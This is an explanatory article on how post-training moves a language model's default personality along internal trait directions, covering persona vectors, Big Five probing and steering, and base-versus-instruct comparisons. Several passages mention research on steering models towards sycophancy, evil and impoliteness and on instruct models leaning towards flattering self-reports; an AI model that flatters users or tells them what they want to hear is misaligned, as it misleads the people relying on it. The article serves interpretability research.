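# How post-training shifts a language model's default personality along internal trait directions

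## What are internal personality directions, and what does it mean to move along them?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the pieces before it. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, called its internal state, and some patterns in these numbers go along with recognisable traits in the text, such as warmth, hostility or flattery. A personality direction, or trait direction, is such a pattern written as a vector that points from the internal states typical of text without the trait towards those typical of text with it. Researchers measure how far along this direction a model's internal state lies, and they also push the state along it to see whether the text changes. The subject is interesting because chat assistants tend to have a default character that users often find agreeable and even-tempered, even though developers make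 them from text predictors that can take on almost any character.

### From text predictor to assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of development, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) from web pages, books and code, and adjusts its parameters until it predicts each next token well. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. To continue a story plausibly, it has to account for what each character wants and believes. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story completed by the base version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Linda wants a reference from her former colleague David, who secretly wants the same job and writes her a lukewarm one. Predicting a politician's speech or a quarrel on a web forum also depends on what the speakers want and believe, so a base model learns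 to voice many characters, and the preceding text determines which one appears.

Answering questions is only one of the things a base model may do. *Lecture 1* of Lambert's course on post-training shows how two models responded to the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a base model, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, replied with a full sentence about Bush and the dates of his two terms. Even without post-training, a suitable prompt can make a base model act as a rough assistant. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment that placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, which made another helpful answer the most likely continuation.

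Post-training changes the parameters themselves. It usually opens with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training follows, and it works from judgments of which of two answers is better. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a reward model that gives preferred answers higher scores, and then adjusts the language model to maximise

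average reward − β × (divergence from the SFT model).

The second term penalises drift from the starting point, and β sets the weight of this penalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) optimises the same objective without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Many developers then add reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers on tasks where correctness can be tested, such as mathematics and code. The resulting model is called an instruction-tuned model, or instruct model.

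*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such sequence in full. The base models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtrained" on 100 billion tokens of selected material, then trained on long documents. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning followed. For the largest model, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine. The team released the model from each stage, so outsiders can compare them. However, the midtraining data deliberately includes instructions and worked reasoning, so even the base model has already been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text. Comparing base and instruct models therefore shows what post-training adds, but may miss some of what shaped the assistant earlier.

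### The Big Five as a description of text

Psychologists arrived at the Big Five by studying which descriptions of people tend to go together. The five factors are openness (curiosity, imagination), conscientiousness (diligence, order), extraversion (sociability, energy), agreeableness (kindness, cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to anxiety, anger and low mood). Each is a continuous scale. Some researchers reverse neuroticism and call it emotional stability. People usually take a Big Five test by rating how well short statements fit them, such as "I sympathise with others' feelings".

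Assistant text can sit at different points on these scales too. Suppose a user complains that a colleague has rewritten their presentation without asking. A highly agreeable reply might be, "That sounds frustrating, though perhaps she meant well. Shall we draft a friendly note to her?" A disagreeable reply might be, "It was probably a weak presentation. Stop moaning and fix it." For neuroticism, suppose the user points out a wrong total in a budget. A reply high in neuroticism might be, "Oh no, I keep getting everything wrong, I'm terrified I've ruined your plans." A reply low in neuroticism might be, "You're right, the total is 412. Here is the corrected table." The rude reply about the presentation is calm, so a reply can be low in agreeableness without being high in neuroticism.

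When applied to a model, words like "personality" and "emotion" describe patterns in its text and activations, and imply nothing about whether it has experiences. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, use "personality" as shorthand for differences that users perceive between models, and leave open whether models have personalities in the human sense. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that influence its output, but stress that this does not imply any subjective feeling.

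### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each token enters as a vector, and each layer computes an output from the current vector and adds it to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Here, an activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Later layers take the stream as input, and the model computes its next-token probabilities from the final value, so changing an activation at a middle layer can affect both the later layers and the model's output.

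The individual entries of an activation have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole activation space, rotate the model's matrices to match, and get exactly the same behaviour, so there is little reason to expect entry number 812 to stand for kindness. If a model represents kindness in a simple way, it more likely does so as a direction, which is a fixed mixture of many entries. Considerable experimental evidence supports the hypothesis that many traits take this form, though Frising and Balcells acknowledge that models do not encode everything linearly.

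### Building a trait direction

The usual method for finding personality directions comes from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, July 2025). Its core step, subtracting one average activation from another, is older. *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering models towards several values at once, traces this step to the "contrastive activation addition" of Rimsky and colleagues (2024). Allbert and colleagues had also applied activation methods to personality traits before *Persona Vectors*. According to Lambert's *Lecture 13*, the *Persona Vectors* pipeline needs only a description of the trait, from which a language model writes the contrasting prompts. Chen and colleagues applied it to traits such as evil and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and later work covered the Big Five. They also used the vectors to monitor fine-tuning.

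*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps in detail. For agreeableness, a researcher would write one instruction that elicits warm, cooperative answers and another that elicits cold, quarrelsome ones, then put the same questions to the model under both. In the paper's experiments, 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction gave 100 answers per trait. A second language model would then grade every answer from 0 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence, and the researcher would discard those that fail. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which used this method for altruism, kept a pair only if the positive answer scored at least 50 and the negative one scored less than 50. Without such a filter, the averages would include answers in which the model had ignored its instruction.

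For each remaining answer the researcher records the activation at a chosen layer, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Averaging again over all the agreeable answers gives a vector a₊, and over all the disagreeable ones a₋. The trait direction is the difference:

v = a₊ − a₋

Both sets respond to the same questions, so much of what they share cancels out, but any other systematic difference between them remains. If the quarrelsome answers are also shorter, v will partly be a direction for length. Sofroniew and colleagues had this problem with vectors for 171 emotion words, which sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. They collected activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the main axes that together accounted for half the variance, and removed the vectors' components along those axes. They still think some confounds remain.

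Frising and Balcells used linear regression to find directions for the Big Five traits. They had Llama 3.3 70B Instruct fill in a 50-item questionnaire in the voice of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano, which gave each character five trait scores. The model then answered ordinary questions while following each character's self-description, and the regression found the direction in its activations that best predicted each score. Regression uses the whole range of scores, whereas the difference of means uses only the two ends. Because Llama produced both the scores and the activations, the agreeableness direction is only as accurate as Llama's representation of agreeable people. The directions did carry over to new material, cleanly separating adjectives that psychologists associate with the high and low ends of each trait.

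### Reading a position and changing it

To read an activation h, one first scales the direction to length one, u = v / ‖v‖, and then multiplies h and u entry by entry and adds up the products. That sum is the projection:

p = h · u

An imaginary model has activations with only three entries. Its average activation is a₊ = (4, 3, 1) for agreeable answers and a₋ = (1, −1, 1) for disagreeable ones. The difference is v = a₊ − a₋ = (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so the unit vector is u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). If the model's default output, which it writes when nobody has asked for a character, has the average activation h = (3, 2, 7), then its projection onto u is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 + 0 × 7 = 3.4. The large third entry of h does not affect the projection because the two averages have the same third entry.

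By itself 3.4 means little. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, give the number a scale by locating the model's neutral answers between its own two extremes, separately for each of the Big Five:

c = (h − a₋) · v / (v · v)

When c is 0, the model's default is at the average of its disagreeable answers, and when c is 1, it is at the average of its agreeable ones. In the example, c = 18/25 = 0.72. Ma and colleagues then convert c into a trait score using the grades that a judge model gave the extreme answers. If those grades were 10 and 90, the default would score 10 + 0.72 × 80 = 67.6. They limit c to the range from 0 to 1, which could matter for assistants because a model whose ordinary output lies beyond its deliberately agreeable answers gets the same score as one whose output exactly matches them.

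Steering runs the arithmetic the other way. During generation the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activation:

h → h + αv

With α = 0.2, the example becomes (3.6, 2.8, 7), and c rises from 0.72 to 0.92. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use a variant that sets the size of the push as a fraction of the typical activation length in the model they steer. Activation lengths change a lot over training, so without this correction the same α would be a small push at one stage and a large one at another.

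Sofroniew and colleagues tested both reading and steering with emotion vectors. To test reading, they varied only the dose in a message about taking Tylenol for back pain, and the emotion projections shifted with how dangerous the dose was. To test steering, they had Claude choose between pairs of activities and converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

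The Big Five directions of Frising and Balcells worked less well for steering. Pushing Llama along the extraversion direction changed which self-descriptions it picked from a fixed list, but had limited influence on its free writing, and text in the prompt easily overrode it. Large pushes produced gibberish. A direction can evidently measure a trait well without giving much control over it, so a high projection alone does not show that the direction drives the text.

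Directions for different traits may also overlap. Frising and Balcells found directions that were nearly independent of one another, whereas *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work by Bhandari and colleagues that found that Big Five steering directions depend on each other. If the directions for agreeableness and emotional stability point partly the same way in some model, a single movement would raise the measured levels of both traits.

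### Two questions about post-training

We can compare where a model's default output falls along a trait direction before and after post-training. If the imaginary model above had been at c = 0.30 as a base model and at 0.72 as an instruct model, post-training would have moved its default towards the agreeable end. The Assistant Axis is a related contrast between the default assistant and the average of many role-played characters.

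Post-training might also change the directions themselves. It might leave v as it was and shift only the default, or it might change how the model distinguishes agreeable from disagreeable text, in which case 0.30 and 0.72 would be measured along different directions and couldn't be compared directly. Researchers can check this by computing the cosine similarity between the base model's direction and the instruct model's, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. They can also test whether a direction taken from the base model steers the instruct model. Marks and colleagues expect post-training to preserve the base model's directions, because they think the model learns many characters in pretraining and post-training selects and refines one of them.

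Direct evidence would need Big Five directions and versions of the same model from before and after post-training. Each experiment described so far has only one of these. Frising and Balcells took their Big Five directions from an instruct model alone. Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed a model from early pretraining to the finished assistant, but they studied evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. Of these, impoliteness is closest to low agreeableness, and none is a measure of neuroticism.

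## How can a base model and its instruction-tuned version be compared on the same direction?

We can say that post-training moved a model's default from 0.30 to 0.72 on an agreeableness scale only if both numbers come from the same scale and from comparable text. This is difficult for four reasons. A base model has no chat turn, so it has no default answer to measure. When both models respond to the same question, they write different words, which would produce different activations even within a single model. Activation vectors may also have larger norms in one model than in the other, which makes its projections larger. Finally, the agreeableness directions computed from the two models may differ.

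### Getting a base model to write something comparable

A base model may not answer a question at all, so a researcher first has to get it to play a character. *Story Imprinting* (2026), a study of how models pick up traits from characters in stories, did this for DeepSeek-V3.1 Base with a few-shot prompt, which places sample exchanges before the question. One set of samples produced a helpful assistant, and another produced a dismissive, sarcastic character called "Fred".

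The prompt given to the base model can change the size of the measured shift. In an invented example, a base model averages 1.0 along an agreeableness direction in free continuations and 2.2 after sample exchanges with an assistant, while the instruct model's default is 3.0. The shift is 2.0 measured from the free continuations and 0.8 measured from the prompted assistant. The larger figure includes the change from any character to an assistant, which a prompt can produce without training. Without that change, the shift covers only what post-training adds to the assistant that the base model could already imitate.

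Another approach is to write about a character in the third person. Moskvoretskii and colleagues described a man called Alex and had the base model continue sentence openings such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet". For the trait "evil", they also tried dialogues that break off before Alex's next line and short stories that continue from a neutral scenario. The descriptions worked best for collecting data, with 72% of the generated pairs passing the quality filter, against 28% for stories and 14% for dialogues. The three formats gave noticeably different directions, with cosine similarities below 0.5. But each direction made the model's text more evil in all three formats, although the effect fell just short of statistical significance in one of the nine combinations of direction and format.

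If a researcher takes the base model's direction from sentences about Alex and the instruct model's direction from chat answers, a low cosine similarity between them may only reflect the change of format. It is safer to use the same format for both, which is possible because an instruct model can also complete sentences about Alex.

A third approach is to prefill the answer, which means writing its opening words and letting the model continue. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, used this to compare how often base and instruct models express distress. They took 20 distressed answers by the instruct version of Gemma 27B, ten to impossible number puzzles and ten to ordinary questions. They cut each puzzle answer once after 20 tokens, when the tone was still neutral, and once where emotional language began. For the ordinary questions they used only the later cut. Another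 model paraphrased the fragments so that Gemma's style would not affect the comparison. The base and instruct versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo then wrote 50 continuations of each fragment, and a judge scored only the new text.

Prefilling makes both versions continue the same text fragment. If the fragment already expresses distress, the test shows whether a model keeps up a mood, not what its default is, so cutting the fragment early is more informative here. This study's evidence about base and instruct models is behavioural, but one could record activations in the same set-up.

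Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used short openings that don't specify the speaker's character, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", and collected 400 completions for each steering strength. In a separate experiment, they had the instruct version of Gemma 2 27B answer questions in 275 roles, then recorded the base version's activations as it processed those answers, so the base model didn't have to write anything. Reusing transcripts gives clean comparisons, but it only shows how the base model represents a kind of text that it may seldom write itself.

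### Choosing the direction

Researchers can use a direction from one version in the other because post-training starts from the base model's parameters, so the two versions share a coordinate system, unlike two models trained from scratch. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered instruct models with directions taken from base models, and Lu and colleagues steered base models with the Assistant Axis taken from instruct models.

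Measuring each model along its own direction looks fairer, but it mixes two kinds of change. Let h be a model's average default activation and u its unit direction, with B for base and I for instruct. The difference between the two readings is

h_I · u_I − h_B · u_B = (h_I − h_B) · u_B + h_I · (u_I − u_B).

The first term on the right is the change that comes from movement of the activation, and the second is the change that comes from rotation of the direction. Suppose both defaults are (3, 4), u_B is (1, 0) and u_I is (0.8, 0.6). The base model's reading is 3 and the instruct model's is 4.8, so agreeableness seems to have risen by 1.8 even though the activation has not moved.

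Using a single fixed direction avoids this problem but introduces another bias. An instruct model's agreeable answers may differ from its disagreeable ones in ways peculiar to assistants, such as closing with offers of further help. A base model's text would then score low on a direction built from these answers, partly because it lacks those mannerisms. A direction built from the base model could miss forms of agreeableness that only the assistant shows. Measuring the shift along both models' directions therefore makes sense, and the result is more trustworthy if the two measurements roughly agree.

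### Separating the text from the weights

Even along one fixed direction, the two defaults differ for two reasons: the models write different text, and they process the same text differently. Let P(W, T) be the average projection when a model with weights W processes text T. The base model has weights B and writes text T_B, and the instruct model has weights I and writes text T_I. The total shift is

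S = P(I, T_I) − P(B, T_B).

Now let the base model process the assistant's text, which gives P(B, T_I). Adding and subtracting this quantity splits the shift in two:

S = [P(B, T_I) − P(B, T_B)] + [P(I, T_I) − P(B, T_I)].

The first bracket is the text part, where the weights stay the same and the text changes. The second is the weight part, where the text stays the same and the weights change.

Suppose that the base model averages 1.0 along the direction on its own text and 2.6 on the assistant's text, and that the instruct model averages 3.0 on the assistant's text. The total shift is 2.0, of which 1.6 comes from the change in text and 0.4 from the change in weights. Comparing only the two defaults would give 2.0, while running both models on the same assistant transcripts would give 0.4. Both results would be correct, but the first is five times as large because it includes the effect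 of the text.

There is also a fourth combination, in which the instruct model processes the base model's text. If that gives 1.2, the complete set of invented readings is:

| | Base model's text | Assistant's text |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Instruct weights | 1.2 | 3.0 |

One can also split the shift by changing the weights first and the text second. The weight part is then 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2 and the text part is 3.0 − 1.2 = 1.8. The weight part is smaller in this order because, in the example, post-training changed how the model processes assistant text more than how it processes other text. Averaging the two orders gives 0.3 for the weight part and 1.7 for the text part, but reporting all four readings is more informative.

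A large text part would mean that the base model's activations on the assistant's text are already far towards the agreeable end, and that post-training mainly changed which text the model produces. Post-training could still have had a large effect, because the post-trained model generated that text. A large weight part would mean that the same text produces a more agreeable activation in the post-trained model than in the base model.

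Vocabulary alone is also more likely to explain the text part than the weight part, for which both models process the same vocabulary. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested how much emotion can be detected in stories by averaging static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. These averages reproduced much of the evidence that others had offered for emotion concepts inside language models, even for stories in which the writer could not name the emotion. For example, a story about a man who has lost his job and his wife contains many words that tend to appear near "desperate". Similarly, the assistant's text might have a high agreeableness projection largely because it contains words like "happy", "help" and "together". Recomputing the text part with static word vectors would check this.

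*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) compares base and instruct versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes, using emotions instead of the Big Five. At each size, Hollowell took 171 emotion directions from the instruct version, had both versions process the same 500 neutral dialogues, and subtracted the base model's reading for each emotion from the instruct model's. Claude wrote the dialogues, so these differences amount to a weight part, with no text part. They therefore don't measure how emotional either version's own writing is.

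The choice of tokens to measure also matters. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether a human or an AI had written various German texts. For two models with checkpoints from each training stage, Laubrock swapped internal states between the base and fine-tuned versions to see which states accounted for the change in the answers. From the middle layers on, the change came from states at positions after the text rather than states on the text itself. The study tested authorship judgments, not personality, but its result suggests that a researcher who measured only the tokens of the user's message could miss a change that appears just before or during the answer.

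Chat templates, the special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the instruct model's begins, raise a related problem. Laubrock cites work by Minder and colleagues suggesting that much of what chat training adds is concentrated at these markers. Leaving them out gives both models identical, familiar text, but the instruct model may then act less like an assistant than usual. If they are kept, the base model has to process symbols it has hardly seen. The best available approach is to run the instruct model with and without the markers and report how much its projection changes.

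### Putting two models on one scale

In the worked example, the weight part was the difference between 2.6 and 3.0. If post-training had only made every activation about 15% longer, 2.6 would have become 3.0 even though the activations still pointed the same way. Dividing each projection by the typical activation length in the model and layer that produced it corrects for this. If the typical length was 10 in the base model and 11.5 in the instruct model, both projections become about 0.26 and the weight part disappears.

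Steering needs the same correction, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues add α · μ · v / ‖v‖ to the activations at a given layer, where α is the steering coefficient and μ is the average activation length at that layer in the model being steered. Lu and colleagues also scale by average length, which they measure on a large collection of real chats.

A second distortion remains after correcting for length. A model's activations tend to share a large common component whatever the text is about, and this component contributes to the projection on every direction. In Hollowell's study, the base and instruct readings for the 171 emotions correlated at more than 0.99 at all three model sizes. When Hollowell subtracted each model's mean activation, leaving only what varied from one dialogue to another, the correlation fell to 0.83 in the smallest model and 0.95 in the largest. In the middle one it fell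 to −0.12 because of a few dimensions with very high variance.

Subtracting a mean can also remove too much. If the mean is each model's average activation on its own default answers, subtracting it removes the shift in the default. It is better to subtract the average on unrelated text, such as solutions to maths problems. *Personality Vector* (2025) used maths as a control in this way when comparing an instruct model with versions trained further towards particular personalities. Their activations on maths problems did not differ significantly, which suggests that the personality training had not shifted activations on every kind of text. In the worked example, if the weight part was 0.4 on the assistant's answers and 0.3 on maths, only 0.1 would be specific to the assistant's conversational text.

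The neutral interpolation of Ma and colleagues, c = (h − a₋) · v / (v · v), corrects for both length and the common component because it measures the default against the model's own two poles. If post-training only multiplied every activation by a factor s and added a constant vector b, then b would cancel in both h − a₋ and v, and each would be multiplied by s. The numerator and denominator would both be multiplied by s², so c would stay the same.

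However, c also depends on how well each model can act out the two extremes. Suppose that a base model's disagreeable answers average 0 along the direction, its agreeable answers 4 and its default answers 3, so that c = (3 − 0)/(4 − 0) = 0.75. Post-training leaves the default and agreeable averages unchanged, but the instruct model gives only half-hearted insults when asked to be disagreeable, and these average 2. Its c is (3 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 0.5. The value falls because the model has become worse at playing someone disagreeable, even though its default is as agreeable as before. The positions of the two extremes should therefore be published along with c. For this comparison, c should also be allowed to fall below 0 or rise above 1.

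Ma and colleagues tested the method only on instruct models and found its scores very stable. When they varied the questions, the neuroticism score of Qwen 2.5 7B had a standard deviation of 0.8 points out of 100, compared with 2.9 when a judge model graded open answers and 18.1 on a 50-item questionnaire. But a stable score can still be wrong. Llama 3 8B scored about 32 on neuroticism by interpolation and about 12 when graded by the judge. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that neutral answers may not lie near the straight line between the two poles, which could explain the gap, because projection gives an answer a position on the line however far away it is.

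Random control directions show whether a shift along a trait direction is larger than chance would produce. If the default activation moves a total distance D in a space with d dimensions, its shift along a random unit vector will typically be about D/√d. With 4,096 dimensions and a total movement of 12.8, that is 12.8/64 = 0.2, so a shift of 2.0 along the agreeableness direction would be ten times the typical shift along a random direction.

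Random directions are a fairly easy test because activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a random vector mostly misses the directions in which real texts differ. Shuffling the labels is a stricter test. The researcher takes the same agreeable and disagreeable answers, flips each label with probability one half, and recomputes the difference of means. The resulting direction comes from the same answers but no longer separates the agreeable ones from the disagreeable ones.

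Moskvoretskii and colleagues used both controls for steering, with three random seeds at each of five checkpoints. Their real trait vectors had effects three to ten times as large as those of the controls. For sycophancy, the controls lowered the score in eight of ten cases, so their effect is a better baseline for steering than zero. Both kinds of control would also work for projections, and it would help to add a direction for an unrelated property, such as answer length.

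### Moved, rotated or easier to steer

When people say that post-training "changed a model's agreeableness", they may mean that the model's default position along the agreeableness direction moved, that the direction itself rotated, or that the model now responds differently to steering along it. Any one of these can be true without the others.

Showing that the default moved requires measuring both models' defaults along the same fixed direction, with the corrections for length and for the common component. These measurements can show that the model's internal state has become more like its state on agreeable text, but not that its output has become more agreeable. In Laubrock's experiments, simple classifiers could tell human from AI texts using the models' activations, but the models' own answers often ranked the texts in the wrong order. For personality, one would therefore also want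 ratings of what the two models write.

Cosine similarity between the two models' directions tests for rotation. It doesn't measure how far the default has shifted, and the default can move a long way along a direction that hasn't changed. Noise in the directions also lowers the similarity. To estimate this noise, one can split the base model's answers into random halves and compute a direction from each. If these two directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.8, then a similarity of 0.8 between base and instruct is no evidence of rotation. Even if the direction did rotate, the old one may still be useful, as the three formats for "evil" showed.

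Steerability is how much a model's text changes for a push of a given size. Researchers often use different sizes for the base and instruction-tuned models because they adjust the push to keep the text coherent. For impoliteness in the Apertus model, Moskvoretskii and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.15 on the base versions and 0.7 on the instruct version. This was sensible for their aim, which was to find out whether steering works at all. Finding out which version is easier to steer would require trying the same range of pushes on both and comparing how much the text changes at each size.

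The comparison also depends on where each model starts. A model that scores 95 out of 100 for agreeableness by default can gain at most five points, however sensitive it is to steering, so one should steer in both directions. A strong response to steering doesn't show where the default was. For instance, Lu and colleagues' steering of base models shows which characters the Assistant Axis promotes in them, but not where their ordinary text falls along it.

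### The nearest studies on the Big Five

No published study seems to report where a base model and its instruct version fall by default along the same Big Five directions. Two studies come close by comparing the internal representation of these traits before and after instruction tuning.

Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, instructed models to answer as an agreeable, an extraverted or a neurotic character. At each layer, they trained a linear classifier to predict from the activations which character the model was about to play. Their models included base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In the middle and upper layers, the activations of most instruct models contained 1% to 3% more usable information about the character than those of their base versions. There was little room for a larger difference,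 because the maximum with three equally common characters is ln 3, or about 1.099, and the base version of Llama already reached 1.08 to 1.09 in the upper layers. The classifiers also cannot place a model's default personality on an agreeableness scale, because they separate agreeable characters from neurotic and extraverted ones rather than from disagreeable ones.

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, built high-versus-low directions for all five traits and for eleven other psychological scales, such as loneliness and empathic concern. They used seven base models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families and their seven instruct versions. Each prompt described a person through questionnaire answers. Answers on one scale were at the maximum in the "high" version and at the minimum in the "low" version, while answers on the other scales were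 random. They then gave the model 20 open-ended questions and took the difference between the average activations for the two versions as the direction. Base and instruct models received identical raw text with no chat markers, which removes one of the main obstacles to a fair comparison.

Hsu and colleagues compared the cosine similarities among the 16 directions with the correlations among the same 16 scales in 272 Taiwanese students. If people who score high on neuroticism also tend to be lonely, the directions for neuroticism and loneliness should point partly the same way. This tests how the directions are arranged relative to one another inside each model, so it would not detect a rotation that turned all 16 together and kept the angles between them the same. The study also did not record where a default answer falls along these directions.

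With the high-versus-low prompts, the match with the students was 0.66 (where 1 is perfect) for the instruct version of Qwen 14B and only 0.13 for the base version. When Hsu and colleagues instead trained a regression to predict the students' answers from the activations, the correlations among its predictions matched the human ones about equally well for both versions, at 0.84 and 0.82. Because the regression was trained on human answers, it could find information in the base model that the prompts had failed to bring out. A weak direction in a base model may therefore result from the prompts used to extract it rather than from a lack of structure in the model.

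## What personality do models report before and after post-training?

Researchers usually study a model's personality by giving it a questionnaire written for people. The Big Five Inventory (BFI), for example, has 44 items that complete the sentence "I see myself as someone who...", such as "worries a lot" or "has a forgiving nature". The model rates each item from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), and the researchers average its ratings for each trait. They reverse the ratings for some items, so that agreeing with "starts quarrels with others" lowers the agreeableness score. The resulting self-report is direct evidence about the Big Five traits, but only as they appear in the model's output, because the researchers don't examine its activations.

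According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review, language models usually score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism. Finding out how much of this profile comes from post-training requires giving the same questionnaire to base models.

### Six base models and their instruct versions

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave the BFI to six base models and their instruct versions. The models came from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families and had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered every item 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts (opening instructions) and three temperatures (settings for sampling randomness). The models also filled in a questionnaire on self-regulation, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals.

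The base and post-trained models were tested slightly differently. The prompt for base models ended with "My rating is" so that they would naturally continue with a number. One of the three system prompts was "You are a helpful assistant", which may have pushed the base models towards the assistant character and made the measured difference smaller.

Han and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to predict whether a set of answers came from an instruct model, using the six trait scores. Higher openness (coefficient 1.48) and higher agreeableness (0.74) made an instruct model more likely, and higher neuroticism (−1.20) made it less likely. The coefficients for conscientiousness (−0.61) and extraversion (−0.12) were not significant. Agreeableness is the weakest of the three significant results, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 1.44.

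These coefficients are changes in log-odds per standard deviation. If one set of answers is a standard deviation higher in openness than another and equal on the other scores, the odds that it came from an instruct model are about 4.4 (e^1.48) times as high. The factor is about 2.1 for agreeableness and about 0.3 for neuroticism.

Han and colleagues also restate the coefficients as shifts in the scores themselves. They write that instruct models are about 1.5 standard deviations higher in openness, half a standard deviation higher in agreeableness and one lower in neuroticism. This does not follow, because a logistic coefficient depends on how much the two groups overlap as well as on the distance between their averages. Suppose that openness were the only predictor, that the groups were equally large, and that the scores in each followed a normal curve with the same variance σ². If the averages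 differ by Δ, the coefficient is

β = Δ / σ².

Standardising the scores makes the total variance 1, and this total is the variance within the groups plus the variance between them, σ² + Δ²/4. Therefore

β = Δ / (1 − Δ²/4),

and a coefficient of 1.48 corresponds to a difference of about 1.06 standard deviations, not 1.5.

Even this conversion fails with six predictors, because each coefficient measures what a trait adds after accounting for the other five. If openness and conscientiousness rose together, the regression might attribute the whole difference to openness, so the result for conscientiousness doesn't show that its average stayed the same. The size of each shift has to come from the average scores, which Han and colleagues plot for both groups. These averages confirm the directions, with the instruct models scoring higher on openness, agreeableness and self-regulation, and lower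 on neuroticism.

### Steadier and more coherent answers

The instruct models' scores also varied significantly less on every trait except agreeableness (p = 0.54). The size of the reduction is unclear, so only its direction is safe to cite. Han and colleagues put it at 40.0% for the Big Five and 45.1% for self-regulation in their introduction, but at 60–66% in the caption of the figure that shows the result. The caption refers to the median absolute deviation, while the introduction doesn't name a measure, so the two sets of percentages may describe different things.

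Han and colleagues also tested whether the traits are related as they are in people, who tend to have more self-control if they are conscientious and less if they are neurotic. They regressed self-regulation on the Big Five, separately for base and instruct models. In the instruct models, all five traits were significant, with coefficients (apparently in raw questionnaire points) of 23.3 for extraversion, 15.2 for openness, 12.3 for conscientiousness, 11.4 for agreeableness and −16.3 for neuroticism. In the base models, only conscientiousness (7.6) and agreeableness (6.6) were significant.

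This pattern could mean that post-training gives a model a more unified character, or that instruct models lean towards answers that make them look good, more strongly in some runs than in others. In the second case, the attractive traits would rise and fall together, and neuroticism would move the opposite way. The result for extraversion fits the second explanation fairly well. Human studies disagree about whether extraverts have more self-control, yet extraversion had the largest coefficient.

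### Which parts of the profile recur in other tests

In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) built a test called TRAIT that comes closer to what assistants do. It has 8,000 multiple-choice questions about concrete situations. In one, someone takes walks to clear their mind, but the walks have become sociable rather than peaceful because they invited friends. The model chooses among four pieces of advice, two typical of high extraversion and two of low extraversion.

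Lee and colleagues used TRAIT to follow one model through post-training, from the base version of Llama 2 7B through SFT to DPO. The SFT step agrees with the BFI results on agreeableness and neuroticism, but not on openness:

| Trait | Instruct compared with base, BFI (Han and colleagues) | Change from base to SFT, TRAIT points out of 100 (Lee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | higher | +22.9 |
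| Neuroticism | lower | −16.5 |
| Openness | higher | −8.2 |
| Conscientiousness | no significant difference | +10.4 |
| Extraversion | no significant difference | −22.9 |

DPO then changed each of the five scores by at most 2.7 points. In a broader comparison, five post-trained models also scored lower than four base models on openness (56.3 vs. 67.8) but higher on agreeableness (78.3 vs. 66.7). This comparison is less informative because it compares GPT-4 and Claude with much smaller base models from other developers.

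The disagreement about openness may come from the kind of question each test uses. Many openness items in the BFI describe attractive qualities, such as "is inventive". In TRAIT, the model has to recommend something to a person, and the familiar option is often the safer one. So a model could endorse inventiveness in general and still give conventional advice.

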